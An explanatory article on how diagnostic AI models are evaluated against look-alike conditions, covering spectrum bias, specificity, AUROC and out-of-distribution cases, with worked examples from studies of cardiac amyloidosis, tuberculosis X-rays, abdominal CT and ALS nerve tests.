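# Testing medical AI on look-alike conditions

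## What are look-alike conditions, and why can a diagnostic AI be unprepared for them?

A look-alike condition, or mimic, is a disease that resembles another closely enough for a doctor or a computer program to confuse the two. Mimics are a problem for diagnostic AI, which is software that uses a scan, a heart tracing or laboratory values to score how likely a patient is to have a disease. Developers often train a model on data from patients who definitely have the disease and from healthy people. Clinics then use it on people who are ill, but not necessarily with that disease.

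An ultrasound scan of an older patient may show an unusually thick wall in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Years of high blood pressure can cause this, because the muscle grows as it works against the pressure. Cardiac amyloidosis can also cause it. *Echocardiographic Red Flags in Wild-Type Transthyretin Amyloidosis* describes this disease as a buildup of misfolded protein between the heart muscle cells. The buildup thickens the wall although the muscle has not really grown.

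A doctor faced with this scan draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. The review *Closing the diagnostic gap in transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis* lists the possible causes of a thick heart wall in older adults: heart disease from high blood pressure, an inherited thickening called hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the effects of a narrowed aortic valve, two types of amyloidosis and, less often, Fabry disease or sarcoidosis. Amyloidosis and high blood pressure both thicken the wall symmetrically, but other tests can help distinguish them. The electrical signal on an electrocardiogram (ECG) tends to be high with high blood pressure and low or low-normal with amyloidosis, and one of the two types of amyloidosis shows up on a bone scan. The ECG is less useful than its reputation suggests, because the mismatch between a thick wall and a weak signal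 is uncommon before late disease, according to the European Society of Cardiology. A model that receives only ultrasound images has neither the ECG nor the bone scan.

The target disease is the disease that developers want a model to detect. To check the model, they need a reference standard, which is the best available way to establish the true diagnosis. For cardiac amyloidosis, the gold standard is still a biopsy of the heart muscle, according to *Transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis*, though doctors now often rely on imaging. A confirmed case is a patient shown by the reference standard to have the target disease.

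People in a test who don't have the target disease are controls. Healthy controls have no relevant disease, while sick controls have some other disease, which need not be a mimic. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical study of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and sore throats, with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. A patient with a bad knee is a sick control in that study but not a mimic, because a knee problem doesn't look like a throat infection.

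The diagnosis of a look-alike condition can also rest on weaker evidence than that of the target disease. In the heart-imaging study *Automated extracellular volume fraction measurement for diagnosis and prognostication*, researchers used heart biopsies to confirm the type of amyloidosis. For hypertensive heart disease, a look-alike, they required a history of high blood pressure, an enlarged heart muscle on ultrasound and no other apparent cause.

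### Measuring accuracy

Most diagnostic models produce a score rather than a yes or no. Someone has to pick a threshold, and a score above it counts as positive. Here are invented results for a hypothetical cardiac amyloidosis model tested on 200 people, half of them confirmed cases.

| | Amyloidosis (100 people) | No amyloidosis (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 16 |
| Negative result | 10 | 84 |

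Sensitivity is the share of people with the target disease who test positive, here 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 84%. Both terms go back to Yerushalmy in 1947. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, describes them as a test's capacity for correct diagnosis in confirmed positive and confirmed negative cases, respectively. Each figure is calculated from one column of the table and gives no information about the other column.

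Validating a model only on confirmed cases measures its sensitivity, but not how well it rules out the disease in other patients. Suppose a company runs its model on 100 patients with biopsy-proven amyloidosis and reports that it found 90 of them. A program that returned a positive result for everyone would have found all 100. The study doesn't show how the model would classify a patient who has high blood pressure instead.

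Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more true cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Because sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, researchers often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not. Usher-Smith and colleagues define AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease ranks higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. The invented test has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of one person with amyloidosis and one without, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the person with amyloidosis has the higher score. Calculating it requires everyone's individual score, which the table above does not show.

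Specificity and AUROC both depend on which people without amyloidosis are in the right-hand column. Suppose that 80 of those 100 people were healthy and 20 had thick hearts from high blood pressure, and that 4 of the 16 false positives came from the healthy group and 12 from the high blood pressure group. Specificity is then 76/80, or 95%, in the healthy group and 8/20, or 40%, in the high blood pressure group. The 40% is a per-mimic specificity, meaning it is computed for one mimic alone. The pooled specificity of 84% describes neither group, and the investigators could raise it to 95% or lower it to 40% by recruiting different controls, without changing the model.

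AUROC averages in the same way. If the model ranks 98% of pairs correctly when the control is healthy and 70% when the control has high blood pressure, the pooled AUROC is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 0.92, which most readers would take to mean the model is very good.

### Missing from training, or missing from the test

Developers can leave a mimic out of the training data, the test data, or both, and these omissions are easy to confuse.

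If the training data included hearts thickened by high blood pressure, labelled "no amyloidosis", the model had a chance to learn the difference. It may still do badly if the difference is slight or the examples were few, but its mistakes are ordinary errors on a familiar kind of case. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar data set from cancer pathology, and trains a classifier on tissue images with labels for both dividing cells and "imposters", cells that only look as if they are dividing.

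Now suppose the training data included only healthy hearts and hearts with confirmed amyloidosis. High blood pressure would then be a diagnosis absent from the training data. Machine-learning researchers call such a case out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different population than the training data. The model will still produce a score, even though nothing in its training provided a basis for classifying this heart as either amyloidosis or healthy.

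A mimic can also be missing from the test set alone. For example, a model may have trained on patients with high blood pressure, so they are not out-of-distribution (OOD), but if the test set leaves them out, the published specificity doesn't show how the model does on them. Leaving mimics out of the test set hides the model's failures on them, whether or not it saw them in training. A model could score high on such a test even if it calls nearly all mimics positive.

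Whether an unseen mimic counts as OOD can depend on how the model's classes are labelled. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, counts an input as OOD only under semantic shift, where the test data contain classes that the training data lacked. It separates this from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but look different because of lighting, style or image quality. For a model that sorts hearts into "amyloidosis" and "healthy", a heart damaged by high blood pressure is plainly a new class, because neither label is correct. If the second label is "no amyloidosis", that label is correct, though the model never trained on an example of this kind. The difference matters little to a clinic, since the diagnosis is new to the model either way.

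### A new disease is not the same as a new hospital

OOD cases can lie close to the training data or far from it. Gutbrod and colleagues give the example of a model that distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. Scans from a type of machine absent from the training data are a covariate shift. Brain scans that show a stroke or a large tumour are "near" OOD, because the organ and the type of image are familiar but the disease is not. Scans of the heart or the abdomen are "far" OOD. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. They count unseen classes from the same data set as near OOD, and connect them to the clinical task of spotting diseases absent from the training data. They count a change in the type of imaging as far OOD.

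Papers do not all use "near-OOD" in the same way, though. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) gives the example of a side-view chest X-ray shown to a model trained on frontal ones, which need not involve a new disease. Gutbrod and colleagues themselves count CT scans of their original subjects as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged. So a good result on near-OOD data may not show how well a model handles mimics, and readers have to check what the data contained. Even an unseen disease is not necessarily a mimic. A large brain tumour does not look much like Alzheimer's disease, whereas another form of dementia might.

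Much of the worry about using medical AI in new places concerns changes other than look-alike conditions. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) lists differences in patient populations, institutional practices and data collection, along with changes in care over time, as reasons why a model's performance may fall when it moves. The usual safeguard is to validate the model at a second hospital, which tests whether it works with a different scanner or population. This validation covers look-alike conditions only if the second hospital's test set includes them.

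There is often no reason to expect a test at a second hospital to include look-alike conditions. Investigators there may gather confirmed cases from one source and controls from another, which is called case-control sampling. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that because such studies start with people whose disease status is already known, they tend to pick subjects whose status is more clear-cut than it is in practice. A validation study can span several countries without including any control whom a doctor ever suspected of having the disease.

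The alternative is cross-sectional sampling, in which investigators define the sample by something separate from the diagnosis, such as the symptom that brought the patient in (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013, *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*). If they enrol everyone who arrives short of breath, the sample will also include patients with look-alike conditions, in roughly the proportions found at the clinic.

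### Spectrum bias

This problem also affects diagnostic tests that don't use AI. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that clinical studies can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that the term "spectrum bias" came from this discussion of the patient "spectrum", although Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term themselves. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* defines it as studying a test in a different range of individuals from the population the test is for, and reports that accuracy looks most inflated when investigators compare severe cases with healthy controls. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because they consider variation in a test's performance between groups of patients to be inherent in tests, not simply a flaw in a study.

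The bias affects both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity depends on how ill the cases are, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. Specificity depends on whether the people without the target disease are healthy or have another condition, such as a mimic. Kohn and colleagues expect any study whose controls are the "wellest of the well" to overestimate specificity.

Their worked example is a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that rises in heart failure. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that it can also rise in kidney failure and in high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Maisel and colleagues measured BNP in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of these, 842 did not have acute heart failure, but 72 of the 842 had a chronically weak left ventricle and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Those 72 had an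 average BNP of 346 picograms per millilitre, against 110 in the other 770. At a threshold of 100, the test's specificity was 76%. Kohn and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 82% if the investigators had left out the 72. Because the 72 were fewer than one in ten of the controls, the large majority of them must have tested positive to make that difference. A single laboratory value with a cutoff is much simpler than deep learning, but look-alike conditions cause the same kind of error in both.

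### Diagnostic scope

*Diagnostic scope* (Weissman, Zwaan and Bell, 2024) uses its title phrase to mean the range of diagnoses found in a clinical setting. This is like a differential diagnosis, but for a whole clinic, specialty or region instead of one patient's visit. The paper also mentions a second sense, the range of conditions that a particular test can identify. An AI tool has a scope in this second sense, and it may not match the scope of the clinic where the tool runs. If the invented amyloidosis model trained only on confirmed cases and healthy people, its scope is limited to amyloidosis and good health. The scope of a heart clinic that sees thick-walled ventricles includes at least the half-dozen conditions in the differential diagnosis above.

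Moving a diagnostic AI to a hospital in another region can change the diseases it encounters. Gallstones and alcohol are the most common causes of pancreatitis worldwide, but in some regions where the roundworm *Ascaris* is endemic, parasites account for nearly a quarter of cases. Weissman and colleagues point out that this cause may be absent from the data used to develop a tool in the United States.

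Even a developer who wanted to cover every mimic would struggle to identify them all. Weissman and colleagues distinguish the diagnoses actually present in a setting, which they call its true scope, from those that clinicians consider and those that they document. Training data come from the documented diagnoses, whether or not they are correct. There are more than 10,000 rare diseases, and doctors often miss them, so a patient with one may be recorded as having a more common disease. The standard catalogues do not supply a usable list either, because the ICD-10 classification has 71,932 codes, many of them too specific to be useful at the bedside.

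Weissman and colleagues conclude that testing a model on previously collected records cannot reveal that it was trained on the wrong scope, and that only prospective evaluation, on new patients in the clinic, will do so reliably. They give the example of a tool trained before a pandemic. Its training data include no cases of the new disease, so clinicians who follow its suggestions will miss cases of it.

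## Why does a model mistake another disease for the one it was trained to find?

A model trained on confirmed cases and healthy people learns the signs that separate those two groups. Many of these signs, such as a thick heart wall, occur in other diseases too, so a patient with one of those diseases can get a high score. Most classifiers must also divide all of the probability among a fixed list of diagnoses, even when the patient's disease isn't on the list.

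### What the training comparison leaves out

Here D is the target disease, H is the healthy group, M is a mimic, and x is everything the model receives about a patient. The likelihood ratio, p(x|D)/p(x|H), is the probability of those findings in someone with the disease divided by their probability in a healthy person. It measures how strongly the findings favour disease over health. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that someone in the training set with findings x has the disease equal this ratio multiplied by the number of cases per healthy person. A model that learns to predict those odds well has in effect learned the likelihood ratio. The ratio does not depend on p(x|M), the probability of the findings in someone with the mimic, so it carries no information about the mimic.

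Here is an invented example with two yes-or-no findings, A and B, which are independent of each other within each group.

| Finding | Target disease (D) | Healthy (H) | Mimic (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Finding A is 18 times as common in D as in H, and the absence of B is half as common (40% against 80%). For a patient who has A but not B, the likelihood ratio for D over H is therefore 18 × 0.5 = 9. If half of the training set had D, the model would give this patient a 90% probability of D.

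In the likelihood ratio of D to M, finding A contributes a factor of 1 because it is equally common in both. The absence of B again contributes 0.5, so the ratio is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and this combination of findings is twice as likely in the mimic as in the target disease. If a clinic saw equal numbers of D, H and M patients, 32% of those with A but not B would have the target disease and 64% would have the mimic.

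Suppose the model calls a patient positive whenever the ratio for D over H is above 1, which in this example means everyone with A, whether or not they have B. Sensitivity is 90%, and specificity is 95% among healthy people but 10% among people with the mimic. The AUROC is about 0.95 against healthy people and 0.66 against the mimic.

Better training could not fix most of this. A model trained to tell D from M would ignore A and rely on B, but its AUROC against M would rise only from 0.66 to 0.70. The two diseases overlap in the available findings, so no model can separate them well without another finding. Ignoring A would also lower the model's AUROC against healthy people from 0.95 to 0.70.

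In this example, every combination of A and B that occurs in the mimic also occurs in the training data. But a real mimic may produce a scan that is very unusual for both D and H, in which case the training data hardly constrain the ratio. The score then depends on how the model extrapolates, and it could be high or low.

### A fixed list of diagnoses

Many classifiers choose among several diagnoses. They compute a raw score for each one, then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that these probabilities are only relative. They show which of the listed diagnoses fits best, and one has to fit best even if none fits well.

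Softmax turns a model's raw scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With three diagnoses and raw scores of 2, −1 and −1, the first diagnosis gets 91% of the probability. Scores of 12, 9 and 9 also give it 91%, because only the differences between the scores matter. If a raw score measures how well an image fits a diagnosis, an image that fits the first diagnosis poorly and the others even worse can get the same confidence as one that fits the first very well.

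The model will therefore diagnose a patient who has an unlisted disease with a listed one. In a 2019 skin-image contest, the organisers supplied training images of eight conditions and added other diagnoses to the test. The correct answer for these was a ninth category, "not trained". The algorithms chose it for 6% of these images and expert dermatologists for 26%, according to *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). The top 25 algorithms gave 47.1% of these images a malignant diagnosis. Adding the ninth category was not enough, even though entrants knew about it, because the contest's training set had no examples of it.

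A model's confidence is a poor guide to which of these answers to distrust. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of birds and aircraft, including species and aircraft models absent from training. One rule rejected any image for which the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold. It wrongly accepted 16% of the unfamiliar birds overall, but 44% of those to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 90%.

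A stronger image network did not remove the problem. On the aircraft images, it raised the share of familiar images that the classifier accepted and named correctly from 10% to about 50%. But the share of high-confidence unfamiliar aircraft that the classifier wrongly accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. The last two figures exclude lower-confidence unfamiliar aircraft, so they don't show how common the error was overall.

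Results on birds and aircraft may not carry over to patients. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that unknown cases in brain-wave recordings come from ambiguous or rare seizures, whereas image researchers usually create unknowns by withholding whole classes of photographs. Softmax works the same way in both settings, but how often it leads to a confident error depends on the cases.

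### Thick hearts with different causes

One experiment shows what can happen when the training controls are healthy. In *High-Throughput Precision Phenotyping of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy With Cardiovascular Deep Learning*, Duffy, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built three yes-or-no models, each of which used ultrasound videos to detect one cause of a thick heart wall: cardiac amyloidosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or aortic stenosis (a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart).

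Duffy and colleagues trained models using normal controls of similar age and sex, with no patients who had other causes of thickening. The AUROC was 0.96 for amyloidosis, 0.97 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 0.98 for aortic stenosis. When they then introduced patients with other causes of thickening, the models substantially confused these conditions with the target disease. They inferred that a model trained this way would mainly identify thickening, which corresponds to finding A in the invented example.

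The inference fits the errors, but other explanations could too. A model might have picked up some other sign that thick hearts share, such as changes in how the muscle moves. Matching the controls on age and sex prevented a model from using those differences as shortcuts, but it could still use any sign of heart disease.

Their main models used patients with other causes of thickening as controls from the start. On held-out patients from the same health system, the AUROC was 0.83 for amyloidosis, 0.98 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 0.89 for aortic stenosis. The second amyloidosis model faced a harder comparison than the first, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.83 doesn't show that it was worse. The AUROC for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy hardly changed, which suggests that the disease has features on ultrasound that the other causes lack. The section "Does training on look-alike conditions solve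 the problem?" covers how well such models perform in later validation.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the controls on a test's results by keeping the model and the positive cases fixed and changing only the controls, as *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) does with chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

### When the controls are too much alike

The same mechanism can fail in the opposite direction. In *Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening* (Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers later trained models with the same network design on different groups of patients at one hospital to detect amyloidosis from ECGs. They tested each model once against the kind of controls it had trained on and once in the hospital's general patient population. Cases in the table below are patients with a diagnosis code for amyloidosis.

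| Training controls (none with amyloidosis) | AUROC, same kind of controls | AUROC, general patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient | 0.705 | 0.702 |
| Thick heart wall | 0.660 | 0.570 |
| Any heart failure | 0.650 | 0.517 |
| Heart failure with a weak pump | 0.767 | 0.467 |

The model trained against patients with a weakly pumping heart had the highest score of the four on its own kind of test and the lowest among general patients. Its AUROC among general patients was 0.467, slightly below chance, so it tended to rank people without amyloidosis above people with it.

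One possible explanation is that the same sign can be evidence for or against a disease, depending on which groups are compared. Suppose some ECG sign occurs in 95% of patients with a weak pump, 60% of those with amyloidosis and 5% of healthy people. A model trained only on the first two groups would treat the absence of the sign as evidence for amyloidosis. Nearly all healthy people lack the sign, so the model would give them high scores for amyloidosis.

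Matching can also remove a useful sign, such as the weak ECG signal of amyloidosis. When Vrudhula and colleagues matched cases and controls on signal strength as well as age and sex, the AUROC in general patients was 0.636, compared with 0.698 when they matched on age and sex alone. Matching makes the sign about equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and using it would barely help the model tell the groups apart.

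Vrudhula and colleagues compare choosing a training cohort to designing a case-control study, where small decisions about whom to include can change the result. Their labels came from diagnosis codes and were imperfect, so some controls probably had undiagnosed amyloidosis. These errors could lower all the scores, but they would not easily explain why scores fell so much further with one choice of controls than with another.

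### Milder disease and other valve problems

An earlier experiment found a smaller effect. Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, used ECGs from 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients to detect severe aortic stenosis, with heart ultrasound as the reference standard. For their "extreme-spectrum" model, they compared severe stenosis with no stenosis and left out everyone with mild or moderate stenosis, a leaking aortic valve or a diseased mitral valve. For their "whole-spectrum" model, they compared severe stenosis with everything else.

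The extreme-spectrum model had an AUROC of 0.91 on the comparison it was trained for and 0.86 on the full range of patients. Its specificity fell from 84% to 73%, while its sensitivity barely changed, from 84% to 83%. The whole-spectrum model had an AUROC of 0.88 on both the full range and the extremes.

This is spectrum bias, though mild stenosis is not a classic mimic, because it is the same disease at an earlier stage. Milder stenosis can't explain the whole fall in specificity. About 9,600 of the roughly 100,000 people in the test set without severe stenosis had mild or moderate stenosis. If the model had called all of them positive, specificity would have dropped only to about 76%. Some of the extra false positives must therefore have been people with no stenosis, most likely those with the other valve diseases that the easier comparison left out.

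Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest. Most of it came from testing on clear-cut patients, which raised AUROC by about 0.05. Training on them lowered it by about 0.01. In the main analysis, the model trained on extremes scored 0.86, against 0.87 on the same test for a model trained on the full range. In the heart-wall experiment, by contrast, the training controls seem to have had a large effect on what the model learned. This may be because severe stenosis differs from mild stenosis in much the same way as it differs from a normal valve, only less, while a different disease may differ in other ways.

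### Newer evidence

More recent work suggests that many ECG models respond to heart disease in general. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* reports on 233,689 people and five models, each for a different heart condition or group of conditions. Each model's score was associated with a broad range of other heart diseases at least as strongly as with its own target. The models' patterns of association were correlated with one another, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.99. A model that predicts a patient's sex from the ECG did not share the pattern.

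Heart diseases often occur together, which weakens this evidence. A narrowed valve can thicken the heart and eventually weaken it, so a model that detected only aortic stenosis would still give high scores to many people with the other two diagnoses. Associations across a population cannot show whether the model confuses the diseases or the patients have more than one of them.

*Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for detecting bowel injury on CT scans of injured patients. Two of them, MedCLIP and RadDINO, are foundation models, which learn general features from large image collections before anyone adapts them to a task. The other three were trained on abdominal injuries. The study measured specificity in 50 patients with no abdominal disease or injury, and in 58 with an injured liver, spleen or kidney but an intact bowel.

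| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, no abdominal disease or injury | Specificity, other organ injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% |
| RadDINO | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| CNN baseline | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Transformer | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Team Oxygen | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% |

Raythatha and colleagues attribute the falls in specificity to "organ confusion". For example, a torn liver and an injured bowel can both release fluid into the abdomen, so a model that responds to free fluid or damaged tissue in general will call both positive. They suggest that training on labelled injuries reduces the confusion, since the three task-specific models lost 12 to 41 points of specificity and the foundation models lost 50 to 51.

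The table casts doubt on that last step. Ranking the models by specificity among patients with other injuries gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by sensitivity. Team Oxygen made few false alarms but missed more than half of the bowel injuries. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was between 0.58 and 0.68 for all five models, and the task-specific models did no better than the others. Much of the apparent advantage may come from higher thresholds.

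Each model's fall in specificity is harder to dismiss, because the threshold was the same for both groups. The groups were small, and the 50 patients without abdominal disease or injury came from the training data, which could have raised the specificity of models trained on them. But MedCLIP was not trained on this data set, and its specificity still fell by 51 points.

The remaining four models were also trained on patients with injuries to other organs. Their training set was a broad sample of 3,147 trauma patients, of whom only 71 had a bowel injury. The models' errors may come from overlapping signs or from too few confirmed cases.

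## How much accuracy is lost when healthy controls are replaced by patients with other diseases?

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, replacing healthy controls with patients with other diseases lowered the AUROC of four tuberculosis models by 0.08 to 0.31. Three of the models (MedSigLIP, BioMedCLIP and CheXficient) are for medical images, and the fourth, OpenCLIP, is general-purpose. In a study of nerve tests, one look-alike condition barely lowered the model's specificity, while another halved it.

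All four TB models are vision-language models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how well an image matches a text. Without training the models further for the task, the researchers compared each chest X-ray with four short descriptions of TB and four of its absence. An X-ray scored higher if it matched the TB descriptions better relative to the others.

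### The same tuberculosis cases with different controls

The test used 200 X-rays of people with TB, 800 of healthy people and 800 of people who were sick but did not have TB. The researchers calculated each model's AUROC against the healthy group and then against the non-TB sick group.

| Model | AUROC, healthy controls | AUROC, sick controls | Loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.306 (0.271 to 0.344) |
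| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.261 (0.231 to 0.292) |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.140 (0.117 to 0.163) |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.075 (0.048 to 0.103) |

Only the controls changed between the two calculations. The 200 TB images had the same scores in both, so easier or harder TB cases cannot explain the difference. TB also made up 20% of the images each time, which makes the error rates comparable, since they depend on that share while AUROC does not. The two control groups may have differed in more than disease, for example in age, and the "sick" category does not show which diagnoses lowered accuracy.

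MedSigLIP ranked the wrong X-ray higher in about 5% of pairs when the control was healthy and in about 35% when the control had another disease. OpenCLIP lost the least accuracy, but only because it was already close to chance with healthy controls.

MedSigLIP and CheXficient had similar AUROCs when both groups of controls were combined (0.800 and 0.795), but their results differed within each group. MedSigLIP's AUROC was 0.09 higher when the controls were healthy, while CheXficient's was 0.08 higher when the controls were patients with other diseases. MedSigLIP might therefore be better for screening the general public but worse for use in a chest clinic.

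Some of the loss may come from how the descriptions were worded. One of the four descriptions of a patient without TB began with "a normal chest x-ray", which fits a healthy person much better than someone with pneumonia. The researchers tried other wordings on the pooled controls, and CheXficient's AUROC ranged from 0.622 to 0.835. They compared healthy and sick controls using the original wording, so another wording might have given a smaller or larger loss.

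### Pneumonia and lung tumours

The researchers repeated the exercise with specific diseases, using VinDr-CXR, a collection of X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. They compared 164 TB images against 2,051 with no finding, 210 with pneumonia and 73 with a lung tumour.

| Model | AUROC, no finding | AUROC, pneumonia | AUROC, lung tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 |
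| BioMedCLIP | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

The three medical models had AUROCs below chance against both diseases. When MedSigLIP scored one patient with TB and one with pneumonia, it gave the higher TB score to the patient with pneumonia about two-thirds of the time. Reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because MedSigLIP's AUROC against pneumonia would rise to 0.669 but its AUROC against people with no finding would drop to 0.082.

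CheXficient had a pooled AUROC of 0.878 against all 2,836 people without TB. It was this high because 72% of them had no finding, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost against patients with other diseases.

To estimate how CheXficient might perform in a clinic, the researchers took the threshold that gave it 95% sensitivity on another set of X-rays and applied it unchanged to the Vietnamese ones. Sensitivity was 97.6%, and specificity among everyone without TB was 35.4%. The model correctly ruled out TB in only one of the 210 patients with pneumonia and in none of the 73 with a tumour. The threshold was very low, and specificity was only 17% even on the X-rays used to set it.

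The labels behind these figures record what a panel of radiologists concluded from the images, and no laboratory test for TB bacteria confirmed them, so some patients labelled with pneumonia could have had TB. Random labelling errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5 and would not push it down to 0.33, but errors related to how the image looked could.

The tumour group is small, but the 95% intervals for all three medical models against tumours lie entirely below 0.5, the level expected by chance. CheXficient's interval for pneumonia runs from 0.404 to 0.524, so its result on that comparison may be no different from chance.

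CheXficient's training data included VinDr-CXR, so this is not an independent test of that model. Training on the dataset would be more likely to help the model than hurt it, which makes the low figures harder to dismiss.

### Confident errors

A model that makes mistakes on sick patients could still be useful if its confidence were low in those cases, because a doctor could then take them over. To check this, the researchers sorted the X-rays by how far each score was from 0.5. They calculated the error rate among the most confident answers, starting with a handful and expanding to all of them, then averaged these error rates.

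MedSigLIP's average error rate rose from 1.7% with healthy controls to 44.7% with controls who had other diseases. BioMedCLIP's rose from 4.6% to 31.5%, and CheXficient's from 7.1% to 15.4%. TB made up 20% of the images, so a program that called every X-ray negative would have been wrong 20% of the time. With the sick controls, MedSigLIP and BioMedCLIP did worse than that, even though they could hand over their least confident cases.

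These rates depend on treating every score above 0.5 as positive, and the scores are not true probabilities of TB. A different threshold could lower the error rates considerably, but anyone who set up the system using healthy controls would have had no reason to look for one.

### A model that had trained with sick controls

The researchers also trained a conventional image classifier, a ResNet-50, on 480 images of people with TB, 2,400 of healthy people and 2,400 of people with other diseases. On the validation images from the same collection, five versions of the model averaged together had an AUROC of 0.999. Half of the controls in the validation images had other diseases, so the AUROC against those patients alone must have been at least 0.997.

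The same model had an AUROC of only 0.629 on each of two outside collections, Shenzhen and Montgomery. Both contain only TB and normal X-rays, so the controls were easier to tell from TB, and the change of controls can't explain the fall. The images weren't unusually hard either, since MedSigLIP scored 0.907 on Shenzhen and 0.976 on Montgomery without any training for the task.

A likely explanation is that the classifier relied on features specific to its own image collection. The researchers suspected that some images appeared in more than one collection, so they removed possible duplicates and retrained the classifier. The AUROC rose to 0.733 on Shenzhen and 0.678 on Montgomery, still far below 0.999. The classifier's good results against sick controls therefore did not extend to images from a new source.

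### A smaller loss for pneumonia

The loss was smaller in another chest X-ray test, where the target disease was pneumonia. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (Ko and Park, 2025) tested thirteen vision-language models and variants on 4,003 images, then repeated the test on only the 3,165 abnormal images, so that each model had to tell pneumonia from other abnormalities.

Without training on this task, the models lost 0.07 to 0.11 in AUROC. BioViL, for example, fell from 0.843 to 0.738. After training on the full set of pneumonia data, the models lost 0.04 to 0.06, and BioViL fell from 0.891 to 0.830.

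The two chest X-ray studies measure different things. Most controls in the original pneumonia test already had abnormal X-rays, so Ko and Park only removed the healthy controls from a mixed group. Replacing an entirely healthy control group with patients who had other diseases would have reduced accuracy more. Training on the task seems to have helped, although it also raised the starting scores.

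Ko and Park also tested models on abnormal X-rays by asking whether each of two findings was present, when one was and the other was not. A model called GLoRIA classified 87% of the present findings and 89% of the absent ones as present. It could apparently detect that an X-ray was abnormal but not identify the abnormality.

### Nerve signals in ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. One test for it is the F-wave study, in which a technician stimulates a nerve in an arm or leg and records how a muscle responds. The muscle responds once when the signal reaches it directly, and again after the signal has travelled up to the spinal cord and back. The second response is called the F-wave.

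Martinez-Thompson, Mazurek and colleagues trained a model on F-wave recordings from the Mayo Clinic (*Artificial intelligence models using F-wave responses predict amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 2025). The training set had 5,329 patients with motor neuron disease, most commonly ALS, and 40,095 controls. The controls were people who had come to the clinic for the test, not healthy volunteers, and a full examination of their nerves and muscles had found nothing abnormal.

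The model's AUROC was 0.95 on 689 new patients with ALS and 689 controls matched for age and sex. The researchers then ran it on patients with four conditions that mimic ALS, none of which had been in the training data: inclusion body myositis (a muscle disease that causes weakness), cervical and lumbar radiculopathy (damage to nerve roots in the neck and lower back), and peripheral neuropathy (damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord).

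| Group | Patients | Correct at threshold 0.12 | Correct at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 689 | 90.6% | 73.6% |
| No abnormality | 689 | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Lumbar radiculopathy | 755 | 82.3% | 97.5% |
| Cervical radiculopathy | 193 | 78.2% | 93.8% |
| Peripheral neuropathy | 14,574 | 52.5% | 85.8% |
| Inclusion body myositis | 280 | 43.2% | 88.6% |

The lower threshold, 0.12, equaled the proportion of the training set with motor neuron disease. At that threshold, the model detected nine in ten patients with ALS but also gave false positives for more than half of those with inclusion body myositis. Its false positive rate was barely higher for patients with lumbar radiculopathy than for controls.

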